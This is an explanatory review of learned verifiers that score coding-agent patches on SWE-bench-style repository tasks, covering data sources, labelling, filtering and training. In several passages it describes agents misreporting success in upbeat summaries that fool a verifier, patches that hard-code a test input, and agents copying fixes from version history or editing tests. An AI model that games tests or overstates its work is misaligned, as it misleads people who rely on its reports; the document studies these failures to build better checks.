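# Learned verifiers for selecting and rewarding coding-agent patches on repository tasks

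## Repository tasks, agent attempts and the role of a verifier

A learned verifier is a model trained to judge whether a coding agent has fixed a reported problem in real software. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to open files, run commands and edit code. It works in a loop, reading the output of each action before choosing the next. The same agent will often fail at a task on one try and succeed on another, so researchers train verifiers to tell good attempts from bad ones without a person having to read them all. The training data is mostly past attempts whose outcomes are already known.

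Repository tasks come from the public history of open-source projects. On the hosting site GitHub, users report bugs and request features in issues. To address an issue, a developer submits a pull request (PR), a proposed code change that often includes new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. To turn this history into tasks, researchers give an agent the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix. They withhold the new tests and the developers' own fix, called the reference patch. *SWE-bench* (2023) established this approach. It started with about 90,000 pull requests to popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue, changed test files, installed successfully, and turned at least one failing test into a passing one. This left 2,294 tasks.

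### One task from start to finish

One of these tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reports that a function named `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code reads a variable called `kern` before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this task as a good example, since the issue is short and includes a few lines of code that anyone can use to reproduce the crash. The agent receives the issue text and the codebase, but not the tests used to grade its patch.

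Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, give their agent a file editor, a search tool, a command line and a way to submit, with a limit of 40 steps. In a short successful run they show, the agent looks around the codebase, writes a small script that triggers the bug, runs it, edits the code, runs the script again and submits. On the `kernS` task, such a script would be little more than the lines in the issue, and it would crash before the edit and print an expression afterwards. The full record of thoughts, commands, outputs and final code change is called the trajectory, and the code change alone is the patch. The model that acts as the agent is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The successful trajectories that Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens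 (the word fragments that language models read).

The hidden tests then run on the patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. For `kernS`, the new test line checks that the function turns `(2*x)/(x-1)` into the matching algebraic expression. Regression tests, which many papers call pass-to-pass tests, passed before the change and should still pass after it, so they catch a patch that breaks something else. Under the scoring rule given in the survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), a patch succeeds only if it applies to the code and passes every test in both sets. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one unrelated feature therefore scores the same as an empty patch. A policy's resolve rate is the share of tasks it solves under this rule.

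Most of the hidden tests check that a patch hasn't broken existing behavior, and only a few check that it fixes the issue. Pan and colleagues count an average of 9 fail-to-pass tests per SWE-bench task, out of about 133 tests in all.

### What a verifier is for

A model that predicts the result of the hidden tests is useful because those tests don't exist until a developer has fixed the issue and written them. Someone who runs an agent on an open issue has at best the project's old regression tests, which passed even with the bug present. A benchmark does have hidden tests, but using them to choose among attempts would make the evaluation invalid, because the same tests grade the chosen attempt.

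Many repositories also have no tests that researchers can easily run. Old code needs old versions of other packages, and Python has no universal way of installing them. Pan and colleagues extracted 64,689 tasks from 358 repositories but built working environments for only 11 of the repositories, which took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 core-hours of computing.

A verifier can help with selection. The policy attempts a task several times, the verifier scores every attempt, and the system submits the one with the highest score. The best model that Jain and colleagues trained, which has 32 billion parameters, resolves 34.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set, on a single attempt (Pass@1). When they sampled 26 attempts per task, at least one patch passed for 64.4% of the tasks (Pass@26). A perfect verifier would therefore raise the share of tasks resolved from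 34.4% to 64.4%, while picking at random would leave it at about 34.4%.

The same score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the policy attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Test results can provide this reward when tests can be run, but a verifier can provide it when they can't, or grade attempts more finely than pass or fail. Errors matter more here than in selection because a bad reward makes the policy more likely to repeat a mistake, whereas a bad choice among finished patches affects only one task.

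### Execution-free, execution-based and hybrid verifiers

An execution-free verifier is a trained model that scores an attempt without running any tests itself. Jain and colleagues built one that takes the issue, the trajectory and the patch, and returns a number between 0 and 1, computed from the probabilities the model gives to the answers "yes" and "no". It needs no working environment during scoring, so it can score attempts at tasks whose tests nobody can run.

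An execution-based verifier runs tests on the patch. It has no access to the hidden tests, so here a trained model usually writes the tests it runs. Jain and colleagues train a testing agent that explores the repository and writes a script of ten tests for the issue. A patch's score is the number of these tests it passes, but the score is zero if any rival patch does better on the project's existing regression tests. Test results are more direct evidence than a model's prediction that a patch is correct, but the score is coarse, because two patches that pass the same number of tests tie, however different they are.

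A hybrid verifier combines execution-free scores with test results. The version by Jain and colleagues keeps only the patches with the highest execution-free scores, then adds each patch's execution-free score to the number of tests it passes. Because the execution-free score never exceeds 1, it mostly breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests.

An "execution-free" verifier doesn't run code itself, but if it reads the whole trajectory, it often judges from execution evidence. A trajectory contains the output of every command the agent ran, which may include its own reproduction script or half of the project's test suite. This evidence is limited to the commands the policy chose to run.

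In another SymPy task, number 24443, the verifier predicted that a wrong patch was right. The agent's script had tried the fix on two mathematical groups and printed a success message for each. The agent then wrote that the fix worked and submitted it. Jain and colleagues checked which stretches of the trajectory received the most attention (the weight a model places on each part of its input) as the verifier produced its "yes". Of the top four, one contained the printed success messages and the other three came from the agent's own upbeat summaries. A verifier that reads only the patch avoids this problem, but it also loses the reliable test output that other trajectories contain.

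### Passing the tests and being correct

Researchers in automated program repair, which builds tools to fix bugs without human help, ran into a related problem long before language models. They call a patch plausible if it passes all the available tests, and correct only if the program then behaves as it should. Tests check only a few inputs, so a plausible patch can still be wrong on all the others. In the `kernS` example, a patch that looked for the exact text `(2*x)/(x-1)` and returned the expected answer would pass the new test line, but the function would still crash on every similar input.

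OpenAI's reviewers gave that test the best possible mark, but they were asked to rate only whether the tests would reject valid fixes. Whether tests might accept invalid fixes came up only in an optional comment field. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' passing patches, in some cases for code quality alone.

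Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails at the import. In a SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the task description covers only one.

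A "pass" or "fail" label is therefore a decent but imperfect proxy for whether a patch is correct. A verifier trained on such labels learns to predict the test results, including the wrong ones.

### Where the training labels come from

Researchers need many attempts with known results to train a verifier, so they need tasks whose tests run. SWE-bench came with 19,008 training tasks, but these had no working environments. SWE-Gym, released by Pan and colleagues, was the first collection to offer real GitHub issues with environments for training. They looked for Python projects with more than 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and more than 500 pull requests, among other conditions, and left out the repositories that SWE-bench uses. For 11 projects, they installed the packages that each version needed, then checked that the reference patch passed more tests than the original code. This produced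 2,438 tasks, nearly a third of them from the data-analysis library pandas. The tasks are probably harder than those in SWE-bench. Their average reference patch edits about 70 lines, compared with 33 in SWE-bench, and models do worse on them. With these tasks, researchers can label each trajectory a success or a failure automatically by running the project's own tests on the final patch.

SWE-Gym's supply of tasks depends on people having written both an issue and tests. R2E-Gym needs neither because it starts from commits, the saved changes in a project's history, which are far more plentiful than pull requests with an issue attached. Jain and colleagues kept small, focused commits that edited at most five non-test files and 100 lines, then screened them further with a language model. They used a commit's own tests if it had any that failed before the change and passed after it. Otherwise,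 a model that could see the reference patch wrote the tests.

The commit also needs an issue text. A model writes this too, using the code change and the output of the failing tests, and is told to describe the bug without revealing the fix. The result is 8,135 tasks from 13 repositories. The experiments use only the 4,578 tasks from the 10 repositories that do not appear in SWE-bench.

Synthetic issues seem to work about as well as real ones for training agents. With 400 trajectories from each source, Jain and colleagues got a resolve rate of 27.8% from synthetic issues and 28.0% from real ones. That comparison doesn't show how good the labels are for a verifier. A model that sees the reference patch while writing tests may test for that patch's particular behaviour. The instructions also allow the issue writer to describe only the most informative of several failing tests, so the other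 tests can require behaviour the issue never mentions. Tests that accept wrong patches are not rare in this kind of data either. An audit in Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* training project found that nearly a third of the tasks in three public collections accepted a wrong patch.

### SWE-bench Verified as the yardstick

Nearly all of this work reports its results on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with the creators of SWE-bench, because the original set contained tasks that no agent could reasonably solve. Ninety-three software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers reviewing each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue texts and 61.1% for tests that might fail a valid fix. In all, 68.3% were removed, and 500 of the remaining tasks became the new benchmark. GPT-4o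 resolved 33.2% of these 500 tasks, about double its score on the full set.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models were at fault for the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and it found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because the audit covered only hard cases, but it does mean that at least 16% of the 500 tasks are defective. OpenAI also found contamination. Every frontier model it probed could reproduce reference patches or exact details of the issue text for some tasks, which means that this material was in the model's training data.

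OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in place of SWE-bench Verified. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed", but still runs the benchmark on the 484 tasks that work reliably on its machines. Other developers have left out different numbers of tasks, so small differences between published scores mean little.

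SWE-bench Verified remains in everyday use for small open models, where most verifier research happens. Snowflake reported raising a 4-billion-parameter model from 47.4% to 62.0% on it by training on unmodified R2E-Gym tasks, and scores at that level still leave room to measure progress. Contamination of the policy also affects a comparison of two verifiers on the same attempts less than it affects a ranking of frontier models. The benchmark's flawed tests are harder to work around, because a verifier that approves a correct patch is marked wrong if an overly strict test fails that patch. A verifier built on a model that has memorised reference patches could also recognise a familiar fix without judging it.

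## Collecting and labelling attempts to train a verifier on

To build a training set for a verifier, researchers run one or more policies on repository tasks with working tests, usually several times per task. They run the hidden tests on each final patch and label the trajectory a success or a failure. Then they discard attempts that look unusable and decide how many successes and failures to keep. The important choices are which policies and tasks to use and which attempts to discard.

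Pan and colleagues built a small set this way. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted SWE-Gym tasks and produced 491 successes and 5,557 failures. Of the successes, 443 fitted within the verifier's 32,000-token limit. The team also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on successful attempts and ran it on the same tasks, which gave 875 more successes. They combined the resulting 1,318 successes with an equal number of failures drawn at random from the same two groups of attempts.

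Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) collected attempts on a much larger scale for *SWE-RM*. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 and two of Alibaba's coding models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, on tasks from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench (automatically gathered GitHub issues) and SWE-smith (synthetic tasks). The models made over 400,000 attempts of up to 100 steps each, and about 100,000 went into the training set. Shum and colleagues attribute the reduction to the large share of failures, along with unfinished attempts and faulty tool calls.

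They mention only fail-to-pass tests when describing how they labelled attempts. If they ran no regression tests, an attempt that fixed the issue but broke something else counted as a success, though SWE-bench would mark it as a failure. Labels can also come from the code that developers merged, but both of these projects relied on tests.

### Whose attempts to collect

Researchers call a trajectory on-policy if it comes from the policy that the verifier will later judge, and off-policy if it comes from another model. Off-policy data is easy to get, since anyone can run a strong commercial model or download its attempts, but that model may fail in different ways from the policy being judged. Pan and colleagues' fine-tuned model, for instance, repeated the same action three times in a row on 23.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Training data made up only of attempts by Claude and GPT-4o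 may contain few such loops.

Pan and colleagues compared verifiers trained on different data by having each one pick from eight attempts per task. The verifier trained on both on-policy and off-policy data reached a resolve rate of about 27%. Training on on-policy data alone gave a moderate gain. The verifier trained only on off-policy data levelled off near 22%, barely above the 20.6% that the policy resolves with a single attempt.

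But that comparison changes both the origin of the data and its amount. Only 443 of the 1,318 successes are off-policy, so the off-policy verifier was trained on at most about a third as many successes as the mixed one.

Shum and colleagues ran a similar test with attempts at SWE-rebench tasks. The attempts came from the policy under test, from Claude Sonnet 4, or from both. Their measures included AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance), and Best@32, the resolve rate when the verifier picks one of 32 attempts. Mixing the two sources raised AUC by about 0.02 for both Qwen policies, to 0.804 for Flash and 0.751 for Max.

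The effect on selection was less clear. For Flash, the mixed set gave the best result, at 59.6%, against 58.6% with on-policy data and 58.2% with off-policy data. But for Max it gave the worst, at 70.2%, against 71.0% with on-policy data and 70.6% with off-policy data. A gap of 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified is only four tasks. A mixed set is still a sensible default, but the evidence that it helps selection comes mostly from SWE-Gym, where data was scarce.

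### How many attempts a verifier needs

Shum and colleagues trained verifiers on 500, 2,000, 5,000, 25,000 and 100,000 trajectories to measure the effect of training-set size. With more than about 20,000 trajectories, the resolve rate generally rose as the verifier had more attempts to choose from, but with fewer than 5,000, the rate could fall as attempts were added.

Extra attempts can hurt because the system submits whichever attempt scores highest, so a single wrong patch with an unusually high score is enough to spoil a task. Suppose a verifier gives such a score to 2% of wrong attempts. The chance of at least one such score is about 8% among 4 wrong attempts and about 48% among 32. Shum and colleagues think poorly trained verifiers make this kind of mistake on trajectories unlike any in their training data, which a larger pool is more likely to contain.

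Going from 25,000 to 100,000 examples improved selection only a little, but it made the scores more trustworthy as probabilities. The usual measure of this is expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between scores and actual success rates after trajectories are grouped by score. If attempts that score around 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, that group has a gap of 0.3. The conference version of the paper, *SWE-RM* (2026) by Shum, Hui and colleagues, reports an ECE of 0.481 with 500 examples and 0.067 with 100,000. In between, however, the error rose from 0.158 with 2,000 examples to 0.232 with 5,000, then dropped to 0.137 with 25,000. A difference between two verifiers as large as that rise could therefore be due to chance.

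The threshold of 5,000 examples doesn't always hold either. Pan and colleagues trained their verifier on 2,636 trajectories, and the success rate of its picks rose steadily from 20.6% with one attempt to 32.0% with 16. Two thirds of the successful trajectories in its training data came from the policy it was judging, which probably made its task easier.

The verifier did worse on unfamiliar policies. When Shum and colleagues used it to choose among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the resolve rate was 65.4%, below the 67.0% that Max gets with one attempt. Some of that drop may come from the verifier's 32,000-token context limit, since few of those trajectories fit within it.

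### Task sources and public collections

Shum and colleagues also compared task sources. Among single sources, SWE-rebench gave the best AUC and the best selection for both policies. Its Best@32 was 61.2% for Flash and 71.8% for Max, compared with 58.8% and 71.4% for SWE-Gym and 58.4% and 70.0% for SWE-smith. They suggest SWE-rebench may have the highest-quality data.

Adding SWE-Gym and SWE-smith to SWE-rebench left both selection results unchanged and lowered AUC slightly. The best result for Max, 72.0%, came from SWE-Gym and SWE-smith alone. For Flash, ECE was 0.076 with SWE-rebench alone and 0.033 with SWE-smith alone, but 0.138 with the two combined. It's hard to see why two sources that each produce a well-calibrated verifier would produce a poorly calibrated one together, so at least some of these differences are probably noise.

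The final training set draws mainly on SWE-rebench, with SWE-smith and SWE-Gym added for calibration and volume. The evidence is stronger for volume, because going from 500 to 100,000 examples improves results by much more than most of the differences between sources.

Researchers outside large laboratories can now get data on that scale. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) is a public set of 258,134 trajectories, of which 155,144 passed their tests. It covers 51,201 tasks from 1,655 repositories, drawn from R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench. Qwen3-Coder-480B made all the attempts, four per task for SWE-smith and eight per task for the other two. Generating the set cost $130,000, or about 50 cents per attempt.

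Together AI made this dataset to train agents and used only the successes, but the 103,000 failures are just as useful for training a verifier. Together AI removed any task that shared a starting commit or issue text with SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Gym uses a stricter rule and excludes the benchmark's repositories altogether. Without that rule, there is a risk of leakage, because a verifier could train on other issues from the benchmark's projects. Its benchmark score would then be a less reliable measure of how well it works on projects it has never seen.

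Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* is a smaller set of the same kind, with 67,074 attempts at issues from 1,823 Python repositories. It uses the same policy and scaffold as CoderForge-Preview. The scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands, is the open-source OpenHands. A verifier trained on these two sets would learn from attempts on many repositories, but all by the same model.

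*Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) offers more variety. Its 207,489 trajectories come from two policies, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B, each running in two scaffolds, on about 20,000 pull requests in nine programming languages. The paper reports 65,244 successes and a pass rate of about 40.6%, but 65,244 is only 31% of the total. Anyone who needs a particular class ratio would need to recount the labels.

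The public attempts from the SWE-rebench leaderboard come from the widest mix of policies. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analyses 143,209 of them, made by 125 agent configurations built on 117 base models. These attempts cover only 971 tasks, though, an average of nearly 150 attempts per task.

### The ratio of successes to failures

Collected attempts rarely contain equal numbers of successes and failures. Pan and colleagues' first batch had eleven failures for every success, while CoderForge-Preview, which used a much stronger policy, has a three-to-two majority of successes.

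Shum and colleagues held the total amount of data fixed and varied the ratio of successes to failures. They stopped at 2:1 because they did not have enough successes to go higher.

| Successes to failures | Best@32, Flash | Best@32, Max | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 62.0% | 71.0% | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 60.8% | 70.2% | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 |
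| 1:2 | 61.0% | 69.4% | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 61.6% | 71.8% | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 60.2% | 70.6% | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 |

They chose 2:1, which has the best AUC and the lowest ECE for both policies. The ratio hardly affects selection. For Flash, the best and worst ratios differ by nine tasks out of 500, and for Max, the best ratio is 1:4, four tasks ahead of 2:1.

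The large differences are in calibration, and they may have a simple cause. At 1:8, only 11% of the training examples are successes, so the verifier learns to predict failure. Max succeeds on 67% of its single attempts, 56 points higher, which is close to the measured error of 0.541. At 2:1, 67% of the training examples are successes, the same as Max's rate, and the error is much smaller. The explanation is incomplete, since the error is lower at 1:4 than at 1:2 for both policies.

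If it is broadly right, though, 2:1 works well here because these two policies succeed more often than they fail. With a policy that solves a fifth of its tasks, a verifier trained at 2:1 would probably score attempts too high. Lowering every score by the same rule corrects this without new training data and without changing the ranking of attempts.

Other projects have used different ratios of successful to failed attempts. *Dockerless* (2026) describes a verifier trained on at most four failures per success and credits this limit to Shum and colleagues, although they settled on two successes per failure. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a verifier on equal numbers of successes and failures from CoderForge-Preview and left other ratios to future work.

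### Keeping easy tasks from dominating

A training set with equal numbers of successes and failures can still be lopsided, because most of the successes may come from a few easy tasks. This happened to Pan and colleagues with their second agent set-up, which uses MoatlessTools, a scaffold that leads the model through fixed steps. A 7-billion-parameter model made 30 attempts at each of the 230 tasks in SWE-Gym Lite, an easier subset of SWE-Gym. Their training set had 172 successes, and their counts imply that these came from only 36 tasks, with 20 of those tasks supplying 150 successes.

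Their remedy was to keep at most two successes per task. They tested it by training agents on the capped data and running them on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. An agent trained on the 62 trajectories left by a cap of two resolved 9.7% of the tasks, and one trained on all 172 resolved 9.3%, a difference of about one task. A cap of one gave 9.0% and a cap of three gave 7.7%. The cap of two therefore removed nearly two thirds of the training data without visibly lowering the resolve rate, but the results don't show that it is better than a cap of one.

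Pan and colleagues then used the same cap for the verifiers in this set-up and matched the capped successes with an equal number of failures. The cap is arguably more important for verifiers than for agents. If most successes come from easy tasks, a verifier can predict many labels from the issue text alone by recognising easy issues. That would raise its AUC, which compares attempts across all tasks, but wouldn't help it select among attempts at one task, because they all share the same issue text.

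Hu and Chong go further in balancing their data by task. The first stage of training uses one success and one failure from each issue that has both, so the issue text carries no information about the label. The second stage uses all the remaining failures and adds successes from each issue in turn until the two classes are equal in size. They also set aside 20% of the issues, with every attempt at them, as a test set. If they had split the attempts at random, the verifier could have scored well on the test by matching patches to correct fixes for the same issues in its training data.

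### Which attempts and tasks to discard

Some failed attempts can be recognised by their length, without reading any code. In Pan and colleagues' first batch, at least a quarter of the failed attempts had no more than 9 messages, and at least a tenth had 100 or more. Nine in ten successful attempts had between 19 and 87. A verifier trained on all of these attempts could get many labels right from the number of messages alone.

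Most projects remove at least some of these cases. Hu and Chong drop attempts that have no patch or run past 64,000 tokens, which removes 16% of CoderForge-Preview. Ahmad and colleagues drop attempts that reached the step limit, even if the patch passed, as well as attempts with repeated tool errors or changes to the test suite. The remaining attempts are harder to judge and closer to the real problem of telling a good patch from a plausible bad one. Length is still somewhat informative, since failed attempts in CoderForge-Preview take 18% to 28% more steps than successful ones.

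Ahmad and colleagues also look for attempts in which the agent may have found the fix in the repository's version history. Their scanner parses every command the agent ran and discards any trajectory containing a forbidden command, such as one that lists past states of the code. A copied fix passes the hidden tests, so a verifier trained on such attempts would learn to treat looking up the answer as a sign of good work.

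Shum and colleagues apply a more consequential filter, dropping any task that none of their attempts solved, reasoning that its tests are typically too strict or its description too vague. This removes many bad labels, because tests that reject valid fixes cause correct patches to be labelled as wrong, which trains the verifier to reject correct code.

The filter also removes tasks that are simply hard. OpenAI's audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified gives a rough idea of the proportions. Reviewers found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks and found no such flaws in the rest. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. A few other kinds of flaw accounted for the remainder of the flawed tasks. OpenAI's o3 model occasionally solved some of the 138 tasks, so the split could differ among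 tasks that no attempt solves. If it were similar, the filter would discard about two sound tasks for every three flawed ones.

In CoderForge-Preview, at least one attempt succeeded on 80.3% of the R2E-Gym tasks, 73.9% of the SWE-rebench tasks and 64.9% of the SWE-smith tasks. Dropping the tasks with no successful attempt would remove roughly 16,000 of the 51,000 tasks.

Which tasks count as unsolvable also depends on how many attempts the policy gets. *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes the training of a coding agent, uses between 3 and 12 attempts to estimate how hard each issue is. A policy that solves a task 10% of the time has a 73% chance of failing all of 3 attempts and a 28% chance of failing all of 12. The strength of the policy matters even more. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of frontier models on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so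 newer models can solve many tasks that earlier ones failed. Researchers who use this filter would benefit from keeping the discarded tasks and trying them again with a stronger policy.

Losing hard tasks probably does little harm to selection, since no choice among failed attempts can resolve a task. It could do more harm when someone needs to know whether any attempt is good enough to use. A verifier trained only on tasks that some attempt solved has no training examples from tasks where every attempt fails, so it may be overconfident on them.

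The filter also misses some flawed tasks. In the pylint task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, if even one attempt happens to use that name, the task stays in the training set, and all the correct patches with other names still count as failures. The filter doesn't remove tasks whose tests accept wrong patches either, since those tests are the easiest to pass. Shum and colleagues expect a large and varied training set to compensate for the remaining errors, but that can only work for errors that don't follow a pattern the verifier could learn.

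## Training a model to score a finished attempt

Researchers usually train a verifier on labelled attempts by turning scoring into a yes-or-no question. Pan and colleagues set the pattern that most later projects follow. They paste the trajectory, which begins with the issue text, into a prompt and ask whether the assistant resolved the user's request. They fine-tune an ordinary language model to answer YES if the attempt passed the hidden tests and NO if it failed.

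The prompt casts the model as an expert judge and lists four things to check: whether the agent completed the main task, whether it handled edge cases, whether the final solution has errors, and whether the agent verified its work. But the labels come from the tests, so the model learns whatever trajectory features correlate with passing, whether or not they're on that list.

Shum and colleagues use nearly the same prompt but add the final patch after the trajectory. This probably makes scoring easier, because the model would otherwise have to reconstruct the patch from edits scattered over dozens of steps, some of which the agent later undid.

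Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. If the model gives YES a probability of 90% and NO 10%, the penalty is 0.11 if the attempt passed and 2.30 if it failed. When 60% of a group of similar-looking attempts passed, the model gets the lowest average penalty by giving YES a probability of 60% for each. The probability of YES can therefore serve as an estimate of the chance of success, at least for attempts that resemble the training data.

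### From two probabilities to a score

To score a new attempt, the system gives the model the same prompt but doesn't ask it to write a verdict. It reads off the probabilities of YES and NO as the next word and computes

r = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

Language-model software usually returns the natural logarithms of these probabilities, so the first step is to exponentiate them. Suppose that for one attempt at the `kernS` task, the log probability of YES is −0.4 and that of NO is −1.5. Then P(YES) = e^(−0.4) = 0.670 and P(NO) = e^(−1.5) = 0.223. These add up to 0.893 because the model assigned the remaining 0.107 to other words. Dividing 0.670 by 0.893 gives a score of 0.75.

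Suppose a second attempt has log probabilities of −1.2 for YES and −0.5 for NO. Its score is 0.301 / (0.301 + 0.607) = 0.33, so the system would submit the first patch. The score depends only on the YES log probability minus the NO log probability, which is 1.1 for the first attempt and −0.7 for the second.

The probabilities the model assigns to YES and NO can separate a likely success from an attempt that is about equally likely to pass or fail. If the model's written answer were the score, every attempt that got a YES would tie. Using the probabilities still requires only one word of output.

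### Four verifiers that use this recipe

The verifiers from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-RM all use this formula. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a fourth verifier, trained with two passes through a set of correct and incorrect patches. This verifier accompanies DeepSWE, a 32-billion-parameter coding agent trained by reinforcement learning.

| Verifier | Base model | Input besides the issue | Context window (tokens) | Training trajectories |
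|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Trajectory | 32,000 | 2,636 |
| R2E-Gym | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Trajectory and patch | 32,000 | 5,700 |
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-14B | Trajectory and patch | 76,800 | Undisclosed |
| SWE-RM | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Trajectory and patch | 256,000 | About 100,000 |

SWE-RM's base model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it runs faster than its size suggests. Shum and colleagues chose this architecture because leading coding agents use it and it works with existing software. They don't claim that it makes a better judge than a conventional model. Training on 100,000 trajectories took about 20 hours on four H100 servers.

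The four verifiers differ in too many ways for a ranking to show which choice matters. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more useful, and Jain and colleagues ran one on the verifier's input. Their agent has a resolve rate of 34.4% with a single attempt. Their full verifier, picking from 26 attempts, raised that to 42.8%. Another verifier, trained to see the patch but not the trajectory, reached 37.6%, so it achieved less than half of the full verifier's gain.

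### LoRA and model size

The two common ways to fine-tune a verifier are full fine-tuning, which changes all of the model's weights, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes them and trains a small correction to each large weight matrix. LoRA stores each correction as the product of two thin matrices, so for a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, a LoRA of rank 64 trains 640,000 numbers instead of 25 million. This takes much less memory and limits how much training can change the model.

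Pan and colleagues expected LoRA only to save computing resources, and were surprised that it also improved selection. Picking from eight attempts per task, their LoRA verifier reached 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified and the fully fine-tuned one reached 27.2%, a difference of 13 tasks. They suggest that LoRA acts as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting quirks of a small training set.

That may be right, but the comparison was uneven. The LoRA verifier trained for at most two epochs, while the other trained for up to five and so had more chances to memorise the 2,636 examples. Both used a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate Jain and colleagues used to fully fine-tune agents from the same model family. LoRA usually tolerates higher rates than full fine-tuning, so this rate may have favoured the LoRA verifier.

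LoRA is still a reasonable default for a few thousand trajectories, since it takes fewer resources to train and nothing here suggests that it hurts performance. Jain and colleagues used it at rank 64, and the published settings for *DeepSWE Verifier* also load a LoRA of up to rank 64.

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of model size with their second scaffold, MoatlessTools. The verifier reads the issue, the relevant pieces of code, and the code before and after the patch, because MoatlessTools doesn't produce a turn-by-turn record as OpenHands does. This input has to fit into about 10,000 tokens. With eight attempts per task on SWE-bench Lite, a 7-billion-parameter verifier raised the resolve rate of an agent of the same size from 10% to 13.3%. At 32 billion parameters for both, the verifier raised the rate from 19.7% to 26.3%.

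Those gains differ in absolute terms, but each is about a third of the starting rate, and they come from different agents as well as different verifiers. Adding attempts gives better evidence that verifier size matters. The smaller verifier's results stopped improving after four attempts, even when it ranked the larger agent's work, while the larger verifier's were still improving at eight. However, Pan and colleagues used on-policy attempts to train these verifiers. If the smaller one learned only from the smaller agent's attempts, unfamiliarity may explain part of its trouble with the larger agent's work.

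### Trajectories that don't fit

Long attempts can exceed a verifier's context window. Shum and colleagues measured how many attempts the verifier could score at each window size and how well it then picked from 32 attempts per task.

| Context window | Trajectories scored | Best@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
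| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

A trajectory that doesn't fit in the verifier's window gets no score, so the system can't select it even if its patch is correct. Making 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks produces 16,000 trajectories, and only about 80 of them fit in the smallest window. At least 420 tasks therefore have no scored attempt, and the system has to choose among their attempts without the verifier. This would explain why the result is about the same as the 67.0% that Qwen3-Coder-Max gets with one attempt.

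A 32,000-token window covers an average of four attempts per task, but these are probably concentrated on easy tasks, where most attempts pass and choosing well makes little difference. The gains are larger once the window also covers the long attempts.

Coverage explains the last row less convincingly. Going from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens adds only about 80 trajectories, yet the resolve rate rises by 1.4 points, or seven tasks. If nothing else changed, the verifier must have picked a passing patch from those 80 on at least seven tasks it had previously got wrong. That's possible, but some of the gain may well be noise.

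A verifier doesn't need a huge context window if the agent's attempts are short. Pan and colleagues stop their agent at 32,000 tokens, so a verifier with the same limit can read nearly everything it produces. Together AI ran DeepSWE with a limit of 64,000 tokens and gave its verifier a window of 76,800. Problems start when an old verifier is used with a newer agent that works for longer, as when Shum and colleagues tried the SWE-Gym verifier on Qwen3-Coder-Max.

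Shum and colleagues estimate that a verifier with a 256,000-token context window needs about twice the GPU memory of one with a 32,000-token window, and say that two A100 GPUs are enough to run the larger one. They expect little difference in delay because the model reads the whole prompt in parallel and writes one token. That seems optimistic for very long trajectories, since more text still requires more computation, but reading a trajectory once takes much less computation than producing it.

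### Learning a value for every step

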